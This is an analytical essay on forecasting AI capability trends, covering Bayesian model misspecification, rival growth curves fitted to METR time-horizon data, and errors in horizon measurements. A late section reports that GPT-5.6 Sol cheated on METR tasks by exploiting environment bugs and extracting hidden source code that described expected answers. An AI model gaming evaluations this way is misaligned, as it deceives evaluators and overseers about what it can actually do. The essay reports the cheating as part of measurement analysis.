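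If 100 tosses give 56 heads, the odds are 130 to 1 for the 0.6 model over the 0.4 model. Those odds correctly compare how well the two models fit, but they don't justify more than 99% confidence that the coin favours heads, since a fair coin gives at least 56 heads about 14% of the time. A forecaster with that much confidence will expect about 60 heads in the next 100 tosses and give only a 3% chance to 50 or fewer, when the true chance with a fair coin is 54%.

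Even when one model is slightly better, the method becomes "overconfident before it becomes reliable", as Yang and Zhu put it. They replaced the 0.4 model with one that gives heads a probability of 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. The posterior eventually favors the closer model, but after 1,000 tosses the worse one has a posterior probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of such a result is above 1% for every dataset length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

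This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, both too low, the data reliably favour 0.42. By analogy, a forecaster whose trend models are all too slow will tend to end up with the fastest, which is the best of them. The result is unstable when one model is a steady curve that is too slow and the other is an accelerating curve that is too fast. A few chance results can then decide which model gets nearly all the probability.

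Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why biologists often get implausibly high posterior probabilities when they use Bayes' rule to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. The first such analysis gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 DNA sites. Researchers who analyze the same data with different models of how DNA evolves can get conflicting trees, each with very strong support.

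To reproduce the effect, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA for four species that had split from a common ancestor at a single point. The only candidate trees were three that each added a branching that had not happened, so all three were equally wrong. Some DNA sites evolved faster than others in the simulation, but the analysis model assumed the same rate for every site. With long sequences, one tree usually received almost all the probability, and which tree it was varied from dataset to dataset.

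In a second simulation, one of the candidate trees was true, but the branch that distinguished it from the others was very short. With 10,000 DNA sites, the true tree's posterior probability was below 1% in 25.0% of datasets, and a wrong tree's was above 99% in 16.6%. With enough data, the posterior would concentrate on the true tree, but 10,000 sites were too few.

Yang and Zhu doubt that dependence between DNA sites explains the high probabilities, because sites in noncoding DNA are probably closer to independent, yet they produce more extreme probabilities. I find that persuasive for evolutionary trees, but forecasters of AI progress may well have both misspecified models and dependent data, and dependence makes trend intervals too narrow.

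One of Yang and Zhu's other examples shows how the two combine. A balance is fair, so its errors average zero, but one model gives it a negative bias of unknown size and the other a positive one. As data accumulate, the best-fitting bias in each model gets close to zero, so the two end up making the same predictions. If the assumed precision is correct, one model gets a probability above 99% in only 2% of large datasets. If the precision is overstated ninefold, this happens in 44% of them. Treating 27 releases as independent overstates precision by that much when they carry only as much information as 3 independent releases. A forecaster asking whether progress is faster or slower than 14 ECI points a year could then get a confident answer even when the pace is exactly 14.

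The coin problem goes away if a 0.5 model is included, so a defender of Bayes' rule can blame the user for leaving the truth off the list. Yang and Zhu consider this position legitimate, but they answer that three decades of work on models of evolution haven't removed the extreme probabilities, and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference. Their answer is stronger for AI progress, where nobody can write down the missing model.

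### When the posterior doesn't settle on the best model

The theorems in the previous section give conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the closest-fitting model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) built a regression problem in which it fails to do so. They toss a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they draw $x$ uniformly between −1 and 1 and draw $y$ from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma_0^2$. On tails, they put the point at $(0,0)$. The true curve is therefore the flat line $y=0$.

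The candidates are polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50, each with normal scatter of the same variance at every $x$. They include the true curve, which is a flat line (degree 0). The closest-fitting candidate is this line with a scatter variance of $\sigma_0^2/2$. The candidates are wrong only about the scatter, whose true variance is zero for half of the points and $\sigma_0^2$ for the rest.

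With 100 data points, about half of them exactly on the true curve at $(0,0)$, the average curve under the standard posterior follows the noise and predicts new points badly. As the sample grows, the posterior moves towards polynomials of higher and higher degree, although the simplest model had substantial prior probability. When Grünwald and van Ommen fitted the same models only to the points away from $(0,0)$, where the constant-scatter assumption holds, the standard posterior did well, so the points at $(0,0)$ caused the failure.

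Their main experiments, which used independent random inputs instead of powers of $x$, gave essentially the same result. A version with a single large model instead of a list did too, but its posterior eventually recovered, after far more data than a correct model would need. Several standard ways of choosing a model without a posterior, including cross-validation, also had serious problems. Grünwald and van Ommen propose a repair called SafeBayes, which gives the data less influence on the posterior.

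The mechanism depends on the difference between a single model and a mixture, which is a weighted average of models. Bayes' rule scores a family of curves by how well its mixture predicted each observation in turn. Wu and Martin explain that an average of the candidate distributions can differ from every candidate and be closer to the truth than any of them. A family can therefore score well even if every curve in it is bad.

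Suppose, for example, that half of the observations have a standard deviation of 0.1 around zero and the other half have a standard deviation of 1. The best single model is a flat line with a scatter of 0.71, and its average log score is −1.08. A mixture of wavy curves, each with a scatter of only 0.1, does much better. The curves all pass close to zero where the data vary little and spread out widely where the data vary a lot, so their mixture matches the real pattern of scatter. The mixture's average log score is −0.27, even though a typical curve in it averages about −49.

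Each noisy observation removes from the mixture most of the curves that missed it. The remaining curves bend through the points observed so far, and fitting more points takes a polynomial of higher degree. I think this is the most intuitive explanation of why the posterior drifts towards more complex curves. The mixture gives good log scores but poor point forecasts, because the average of the remaining curves follows past noise.

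Grünwald and van Ommen accept that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only cares about the log score. SafeBayes is for someone who wants accurate point forecasts and a reliable estimate of their error. By contrast, Masegosa (2019) argues in *Learning under Model Misspecification* that concentrating on the best single model is the main reason Bayesian methods predict suboptimally under misspecification. In one of his examples, the data are noisier than a linear model allows. The posterior narrows to the single best line, but a collection of lines at different heights predicts better because the spread between them accounts for the noise that the model leaves out.

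For a fair coin, equal weights on the 0.4 and 0.6 models give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, which is exactly right. As the posterior concentrates on one model, the forecast moves toward 0.4 or 0.6 and gets worse.

A forecaster who wants one doubling time to describe the past needs the posterior to concentrate on the best-fitting curve, but a lasting mixture may give better probabilities for next year's scores. Even then, a mixture that is good for one question can be bad for another. Suppose a forecaster models a fair coin as an equal mixture of two coins, one with a 40% chance of heads and one with a 60% chance. The mixture gives the right probability for the next toss, but it makes about 40 or about 60 heads in the next 100 tosses much more likely than 50. Similarly, a mixture of a slow and a fast capability curve may do well on the next release but give too little probability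 to an intermediate outcome three years ahead.

### What applies to 15 to 30 frontier systems

The problem of interval width applies fully to a record this short. Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem is a large-sample result, but *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022), a review of the subject, also covers versions with explicit conditions for finite samples. For a straight line with normal scatter of known size and a flat prior, the posterior is exactly normal at any sample size, so correlated errors make it too narrow even when the sample is small. Müller's remedy does need a large sample, because a forecaster can't estimate the sandwich covariance well from 20 dependent releases.

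False certainty in one model over another can also develop with as few as 15 observations. In the coin example, the odds exceed 99 to 1 in only 1% of datasets of 20 tosses, but a numerical score usually carries more information than a coin toss. Suppose the true trend lies halfway between two candidate lines, each off by half the standard deviation of the scatter. With independent errors, the odds exceed 99 to 1 for one line or the other in 24% of records with 15 releases and 40% of those with 30. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the forecaster ignores it, these figures rise to 64% and 76%. A posterior probability of 99% for one growth curve is therefore weak evidence for that curve, unless the forecaster has allowed for dependence between errors and checked that the curve fits well on its own.

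The final certainty that the theorems describe is less relevant because, with 15 to 30 systems, curves that fit about equally well can all keep substantial posterior probability, and averaging over them still helps the forecaster. Yang and Zhu's result that the posterior eventually favors the less wrong model is also little help, since this may take far more releases than the industry will produce before the pace changes again.

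I don't expect the failure Grünwald and van Ommen found when the candidates are a straight line, an S-curve and a superexponential. Curves with three or four parameters can't bend through every noisy point, so the posterior can't keep moving to more complicated ones, even though AI data may well have the uneven scatter that triggers the failure. Their experiment is also artificial, and they acknowledge that whether similar failures occur in real data needs further study. The risk is greater for a forecaster who replaces simple curves with a high-degree polynomial or a trend that can change pace at any release. Such a model is less likely to have the wrong shape, but it can fit the noise in 30 releases, and the failure appeared in their experiment with as few as 100 data points.

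## Growth curves that fit the same record and forecast different futures

METR's time-horizon record is short, and several researchers have fitted different growth curves to it. The curves fit recent systems about equally well, but when they are extended into the 2030s, some level off at a few hours of human work and others pass a hundred years of it.

### The exponential fit and its rivals

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon $h$ against the release date $d$. The record runs from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to o3 in April 2025, with a horizon of about 110 minutes. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. The horizon reaches one month of human work (167 hours) in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval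 accounts for the limited number of tasks, runs and systems, but is valid only if the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty about the forecast to changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work.

The forecast date depends more on the slope than on the level. From o1's measured horizon of 39 minutes, a horizon of one month of work is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at a doubling time of 218 days. If the true horizon is half the measured one, the date is 0.6 years later, but if the doubling time is twice as long, it is 4.8 years later.

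Kwa and colleagues also tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve, and both fitted poorly. A horizon that grew by the same number of minutes every year from GPT-2 to o3 would have passed an hour by GPT-4's release in March 2023, when the measured horizon was about 5 minutes. The simplest hyperbola, $A/(T-t)$, becomes infinite at date $T$. It grows 3,300-fold between GPT-2 and o3 only if $T$ falls within a day of o3's release, and it then gives GPT-4 a horizon of only 6 seconds.

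They considered two more flexible curves but used neither. A double exponential, in which the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, includes the ordinary exponential as a limiting case, so it can fit at least as well. With only 12 frontier systems, and an exponential that already had an $R^2$ (the share of variation a curve accounts for) of at least 0.96, they expected extra parameters to fit noise. That is a sensible reason to prefer the simple curve, but a high $R^2$ is weak evidence against acceleration. In the earlier seven-year example, where the doubling time fell from 7 months to 4, the straight line has an $R^2$ of 0.986 before any noise is added, yet its forecast for two years later is too low by a factor of ten.

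The other curve was the logistic, an S-curve that starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling $K$. If $E$ is the exponential that it follows early on, the logistic satisfies

$$h=E\left(1-\frac hK\right).$$

When the horizon has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only 10% below the exponential. METR (2026) puts the usual error on a single horizon at a factor of about two in each direction, which would easily hide a 10% gap. In its FAQ, METR calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has shown no sign of slowing, and adds that small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings. The second point is correct, but it undercuts the first, because a logistic with a distant ceiling fits as well as the exponential and a forecaster can't determine the ceiling from the record.

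### Four curves for one record

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several curves to the same test results and compared them systematically. METR first estimates each system's horizon and then fits a line through the estimates. Moss combined both steps in one Bayesian model, based on the item-response models that educational testers use to score exams. Its formula has the same form as the ECI's, with single tasks in place of benchmarks. Task difficulty rises on average with the logarithm of the time humans take, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

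Ability then follows a curve over time. A system has a 50% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length when its ability equals that difficulty, and average difficulty is linear in the log of task length. So if ability rises linearly over time, the horizon grows exponentially. If ability accelerates, the horizon grows superexponentially, and if ability levels off, so does the horizon.

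Moss tried four curves: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law that can bend either way, and a saturating S-curve. These are the dates at which each reaches two milestones at 50% success, with 95% credible intervals:

| Curve of ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
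| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss associates the 125-year milestone with an automated coder in the AI Futures timelines model. Among the three curves that keep rising, the average dates differ by 10 months at the first milestone and by 31 months at the 125-year milestone. At 2,000 working hours a year, the two milestones are about 10.5 doublings apart. The straight line has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, so it takes nearly four years to get from the first to the second. The quadratic takes about two years because its doubling time keeps shrinking.

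Moss compared the fits with a leave-one-out score, which adds up the log score of each observation when the model predicts it from all the others. The four curves' totals differ by at most about 6 points, which would change the odds between two fixed forecasts by a factor of about 400. But if Moss left out one task result at a time, as is usual with this score, the difference mostly reflects how well the curves fill gaps in the record, because a system's results on the other tasks determine its ability almost regardless of the trend curve. A forecaster needs to know how well a curve continues beyond the end of the record.

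Thomas Kwa replied that METR's data go back to 2019 and he expected the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. Moss refitted the curves to all the data, and their scores then differed by only about 3 points. Including the older systems revealed a kink that no single smooth curve follows well, so the four curves may fit the full record about equally because they all miss that kink.

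The power law could have fitted slowing growth, but its posterior favoured acceleration. This is evidence against a curve that has been flattening throughout the record, but not against a ceiling, because an S-curve also accelerates before it levels off.

Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human task times as known. Each interval also assumes that its curve is correct. A forecaster who finds all four curves plausible has to combine them, and the combined forecast gives a substantial probability that the horizon never reaches a month.

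### The date of a singularity

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, and the posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. A simple curve of this kind shows why:

$$h(t)=A\,(T-t)^{-c}.$$

Unlike the simplest hyperbola, this curve has a free exponent $c$, so it can match the observed pace for almost any singularity date $T$. At time $t$ the horizon grows at $c/\big((T-t)\ln 2\big)$ doublings a year. If $T$ is twice as far away, doubling $c$ leaves the current pace the same. Only the record's curvature, the rate at which the pace has been changing, can then help estimate $T$.

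Suppose the record covers two and a half years and the pace at its midpoint is 2.8 doublings a year, close to Moss's estimate. If the singularity is 5 years from the midpoint, the curve stays within 17% of the best-placed exponential. If it is 10 years away, the curve stays within 8%. We would have to tell these two small deviations apart using individual horizons that are uncertain by a factor of two. A very near singularity would bend the curve visibly, but ruling it out would barely change a prior that already gave it little probability.

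A forecast of a singularity date must therefore come from an argument made before looking at the curve. Kwa and colleagues argue that if an artificial general intelligence could do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, its 50% horizon would be infinite, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential before such a system arrived. This argument rests on the definition of a horizon and implies that the date of the singularity is the date of AGI, so a forecaster who assumes that AGI will likely arrive in 2032 will forecast a singularity in about 2032.

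### A sigmoid with its turning point in the past

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that a plateau has about as much support in METR's data as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid directly to the horizons of 15 frontier systems:

$$h(d)=\gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d+\delta_2).$$

The estimated inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, is 6 June 2025. The paper presents this as a reply to METR, which it interprets as having estimated an inflection far in the future. The current version of the METR appendix by Kwa and colleagues makes no such estimate and argues that nobody can predict a plateau from the early part of a logistic curve.

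Ge and colleagues' inflection date implies a ceiling, though they don't emphasise it. At the inflection $\sigma=\tfrac12$, so the horizon is $\gamma/2$, half the ceiling. Their data include o3, released before that date in April 2025, and Grok 4, released after it in July. On METR's original suite of 170 tasks, which they used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 had 109, according to a table that METR (2026) published in January. Interpolating gives 103 minutes at the inflection and a ceiling of about 206 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours. If the horizon at the inflection were instead the 110 minutes that Kwa and colleagues report for o3, the ceiling would be about 220 minutes.

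The reported error limits how far off this estimate can be. The sigmoid's mean squared error over the 15 systems is 27.37 square minutes, so its squared errors add up to about 411, and no single error can exceed about 20 minutes. Even if Grok 4 accounts for the entire total, the ceiling is at most 259 minutes.

### Minutes or logarithms of minutes

Kwa and colleagues minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. This choice largely determines which systems influence the curve. A 20% miss counts the same for every system on the log scale, but in minutes, a 20% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 minutes) counts about a thousand times as much as one on GPT-4 (5.4 minutes).

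To see the effect, take a sigmoid with its inflection on 6 June 2025, a ceiling of 206 minutes and an early doubling time of 80 days. It is within 14 minutes of every 2025 system that Ge and colleagues used, but it goes badly wrong for earlier ones:

| System | Measured horizon | Sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 0.00003 seconds | 0.001 | 262 |
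| GPT-4 (2023) | 5.4 minutes | 11 seconds | 27 | 24 |
| o3 (2025) | 94 minutes | 81 minutes | 180 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (2025) | 173 minutes | 166 minutes | 42 | 0.003 |

The sigmoid is too low by a factor of about 75,000 for GPT-2, but this adds almost nothing to the error when it is measured in minutes. A fit in minutes is in effect a fit to the systems released from late 2024 onwards. In the log fit, by contrast, GPT-2 influences the slope at least as much as any recent system does.

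The log scale is a much more plausible model of measurement error. Least squares in minutes corresponds to normal scatter of the same size for every system, here about 5 minutes. But METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, while the uncertainty in GPT-2's horizon is less than 5 minutes. A weakness of the log scale is that equal ratios between horizons need not be equal gains in capability, as Nguyen and Fithian found for the range from 2 to 30 minutes.

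Ge and colleagues also fitted a second, separate model, which divides capability into two parts:

$$h=\gamma_1\,b(d)\,\big(1+\gamma_2\,r(d)\big).$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the base model and $r$ the contribution of reasoning training, which is zero for systems without it. They tried sigmoids, exponentials and splines (flexible curves joined from polynomial pieces) for the two parts. With sigmoids, base ability had its inflection on 21 November 2024, and reasoning has its own on 6 June 2026, exactly a year after the inflection of the simple sigmoid. They compared all the fits by mean squared error in minutes:

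| Curve | What the fit optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sigmoid | squared error in minutes | 27.37 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | likelihood of task results | 203.69 |
| METR's exponential | squared error in log horizon | 339.93 |
| Two-part model, splines | likelihood of task results | 511.80 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | likelihood of task results | 2,874.67 |

Ge and colleagues caution that they measured these errors on the same data they used for fitting, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that comparing curves fitted to different targets is unfair. The last row shows how much the difference in targets matters. With $\gamma_2$ close to zero, the two-part exponential model becomes a single exponential, so it could have matched METR's curve almost exactly. Its error is still more than eight times as large as METR's, so much of the ranking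 reflects the target used for each fit.

The log score gives a fairer comparison because it scores both curves as probability forecasts of the same horizons. If the exponential's $R^2$ is 0.98, the figure Ge and colleagues quote for METR's fit, the exponential with scatter on the log scale averages roughly −2.8 per system, compared with −3.1 for the sigmoid with constant scatter in minutes. The exponential scores higher even though its error in the table is twelve times the sigmoid's. Most of its advantage comes from the more realistic scatter, so the result is weak evidence about whether growth will level off.

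### Testing the ceiling

Claude Opus 4.5 was the first test of the simple sigmoid. METR added it to the record on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' preprint, but it isn't among their 15 systems. They probably used an older copy of the data, with 28 systems instead of the 33 in METR's January table. On the original suite, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, 40% above the estimated ceiling and above the maximum of 259.

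This result isn't conclusive on its own. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, and one of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR's list of limitations that he had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The lower figure almost exactly matches the ceiling. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake in its fitting method that had raised the 50% horizons of strong systems. But the sigmoid's ceiling came from horizons with the same mistake, so correcting the mistake should lower the ceiling as well.

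Later systems are harder to compare with the ceiling because METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026. The new suite alone raised GPT-5's measured horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, which is above the ceiling. It raised o3's by 29% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Comparing new-suite horizons with an old-suite ceiling would therefore exaggerate the sigmoid's failure. A conversion generous to the sigmoid raises the ceiling by GPT-5's full 55%, to about 320 minutes. Opus 4.5 would then only just reach the ceiling, with a new-suite horizon of 320 minutes.

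In May 2026, after correcting the mistake, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours (960 minutes), three times the converted ceiling. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but an error would have to be very large to bring Mythos down to five hours. The result showed that the simple sigmoid was wrong about both its ceiling and its turning point, within a year of when growth was supposed to have started slowing.

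The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and levelled off only afterwards. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it would have been about 316 minutes when METR added Mythos, or about 490 after the same generous conversion. Mythos is at roughly twice that level, so both the two-part model and the long-run exponential were too low. But METR's chart ends with Mythos, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so it doesn't test the levelling off that the two-part model predicted after July 2026. The ECI record rose again in November 2026, which counts against a general plateau, though an ECI gain doesn't convert directly into hours.

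Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version of their model, a product of equally steep sigmoids with evenly spaced inflections. The product grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its inflection, and stops growing after the last. On a log scale such a curve can only slow down, whereas METR's record has sped up since 2024. The fitted model can speed up, because reasoning starts to contribute partway through and its sigmoid can have a different steepness. The theorem shows that a plateau can follow a long period of near-exponential growth, but not that one is likely in this case.

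The failure of one sigmoid does not refute Ge and colleagues' broader argument. They wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. Many other sigmoids remain possible. For example, a logistic with a ceiling of 160 hours would be only 10% below the exponential it initially follows when it reached Mythos's 16 hours, and it would never reach one month of work.

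### Where the long-range forecast comes from

Suppose two forecasters use only Moss's straight line and quadratic, and want the probability of a 125-year horizon before June 2031. The straight line gives about 0.025, and the quadratic gives roughly 0.9, judging by its interval. A forecaster who puts 80% on the straight line gets a probability of 0.20, and one who puts 80% on the quadratic gets 0.73. If the record hardly changes the odds between the curves, the two can study the same data and still disagree almost as much as before. Giving half of the total weight to a ceiling would halve either figure.

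Averaging over the curves is still better than choosing one, because it makes the uncertainty visible. But the average takes its weights from the prior wherever the likelihood can't separate the curves. Moss sums up the choice between the curves that fit the recent record as "your priors rule here". Those curves all give similar answers for next year's horizon, but the weights matter more the further ahead the forecast goes.

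A forecaster therefore has to support the weights with evidence from outside the record. Ge and colleagues reduce their question to whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning will come, and leave the answer to people who know the field. Kwa and colleagues discuss limits on computing power, which could slow the trend, and the automation of AI research, which could speed it up. Evidence on these questions can change a long-range forecast far more than a result from another system that falls close to all of the curves.

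Longer horizons would eventually separate the curves too. Moss's straight line gives only a 2.5% chance of a one-month horizon before March 2028, while the quadratic predicts one in November 2027. But one month is 167 working hours, ten times the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can measure reliably, so comparing them this way would require new tasks.

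## Errors in the capability measurements

METR estimates time horizons by fitting curves, so any error in those curves enters the trend model as if it were data. The errors tend to be largest for the newest systems, which have the most influence on a forecast.

### METR's success curve

METR models the probability that system $a$ completes a task that takes humans time $t$ as

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta_a(\log h_a-\log t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

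The parameter $h_a$ is the 50% horizon, because a task of that length makes the expression in brackets zero, and $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. The slope $\beta_a$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the task length at which the system succeeds with probability $p$ gives

$$t_p=h_a\left(\frac1p-1\right)^{1/\beta_a}.$$

The 80% horizon is therefore $h_a(1/4)^{1/\beta_a}$, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta_a$ is 1 and about a tenth if $\beta_a$ is 0.6.

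METR fits the curve's two parameters separately for each system. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve independently. If a system starts to complete some very hard tasks, the fitted curve can flatten and the 80% horizon fall, even though the system has only improved.

Until 3 March 2026, METR's software also made every fitted curve slightly too flat, because it subtracted a penalty proportional to $\beta_a^2$ from the log likelihood (regularisation). Most tasks are much shorter than a strong system's horizon, so the data fix the curve's height at short task lengths, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. For example, if a system completes 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 4 hours with a slope of 1 but 5.7 hours with a slope of 0.8. Correcting this mistake lowered recent 50% horizons by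 up to 20%.

### How easy tasks affect long horizons

A note that METR published later that month tested how much other modelling choices matter, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at 12 hours. One test changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change strictly improves performance, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula above, the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

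A steep logistic curve gives a capable system almost no chance of failing a very short task, but real systems occasionally do fail one. Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on easy tasks, but the system succeeds in only 90 of 100 attempts. Its log score on those attempts is −69, compared with −33 for a curve that predicts 90% success. The maximum-likelihood curve is therefore flatter everywhere, including at lengths beyond 10 hours, where there are few tasks to constrain it. A handful of failures on tasks that take a person a few minutes can add hours to the horizon.

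METR tried about ten other ways to estimate the curve, including curves that level off at 99.5% and smoothing methods with no fixed formula. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of the alternatives gave recent systems a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard curve did, by up to 35%.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted each curve and scored its predictions for the missing tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every system did best. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison and found that the common slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Going by METR's figures, the common slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the standard estimate. Its better predictions are a good reason to prefer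 the lower figure, though a curve that predicts existing tasks well may still be wrong for longer ones.

METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. When it left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from high scores on RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

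### Uncertain task lengths

The human times on the horizontal axis of the success curve contain errors too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. Where it has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4.

These errors don't cancel at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose length METR overestimated. Similarly, the top scorers on one exam tend to score lower on the next. A system that completes a "20-hour" task may have done work that would take a human only 10 hours.

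METR estimated the size of this bias by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizon rose, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% under the standard curve, to 7 hours 38 minutes, but by only 6% under the common slope, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This shrank the gap between the two estimates from more than three hours to 13 minutes. That agreement makes a true value near 8 hours more plausible than one near 12 hours, although METR warns that noise could account for anything from none of the standard estimate to 60% of it.

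ErnestScribbler found an error in the opposite direction. METR ignores attempts in which a person failed, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa defends leaving them out, arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

Someone who delegates work to an AI system usually needs better than even odds of success, so METR also reports 80% horizons. Jonas Moss argued in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that these horizons overstate what systems can do by about a factor of ten.

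Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. Moss's "typical" horizon is the length at which a system has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a task drawn at random. Suppose a system has an 80% chance of completing the average task of some length, but half the tasks of that length are easier, with a 99% chance, and half are harder, with a 17% chance. Its chance of completing a random task is then only 58%. At 50% the two definitions agree, because the higher chances on easier tasks offset the lower chances on harder ones.

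Moss estimated the typical 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 21 minutes and its marginal horizon at less than one minute. METR had reported about 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical horizon.

Kwa replied that METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. It fits its curve to all attempts on both easy and hard tasks, so the result is closer to a marginal horizon. A statistician who works with METR added that variation in difficulty already makes the fitted curve flatter. Moss conceded that calling METR's method "typical" was wrong, but doubted that it was marginal either, since METR doesn't explicitly average over task difficulty.

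METR's side has the better argument. Nguyen and Fithian define the success curve as average success over tasks of a given length, which is Moss's marginal quantity, and METR's regression estimates that average directly. The estimate can still be poor at 80% success if the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

But the estimates still differ. For the newest system in Moss's analysis, which Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, Kwa gave METR's 80% horizon as 42 minutes and Moss's marginal horizon as 5 minutes. The statistician had built another Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but its 80% horizons for recent leading systems were about twice METR's. The two models probably differ because Moss treated researchers' guesses of task length as exact, so errors in the guesses look like differences in difficulty and lower the marginal horizon. The statistician calculated horizons only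 from tasks that people had completed. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap and called current estimates at 80% "very prior-driven".

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

The horizon also depends on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public system it had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

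| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are more than 4.5 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress if the doubling time is four months. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the system's ability if it could have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, while counting it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. Discarding those attempts avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a system cheats.

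METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading systems. That is a reasonable basis for a safety assessment, but a forecaster can't use the conclusion as new evidence that the trend has continued.

### When a test suite runs out of hard tasks

METR's suite has had too few long tasks to measure recent systems well. The January 2026 version has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and METR has human times for only 5 of them. None is longer than 30 hours. Repeating a task adds little information, because a system usually completes it every time or never. Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same result in 83% of system–task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

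Suppose a system's estimated horizon depends only on 31 tasks, all about as long as the horizon, and the slope $\beta$ is exactly 0.6. Near 50%, the success rate falls by $\beta/4$, or 15 percentage points, for each unit of the natural logarithm of task length. If each task counts as one independent success or failure, the 95% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Completing one more of the 31 tasks would raise the estimate by 24%. METR more than doubled the number of tasks of 8 hours or more and made other changes to its suite, which lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

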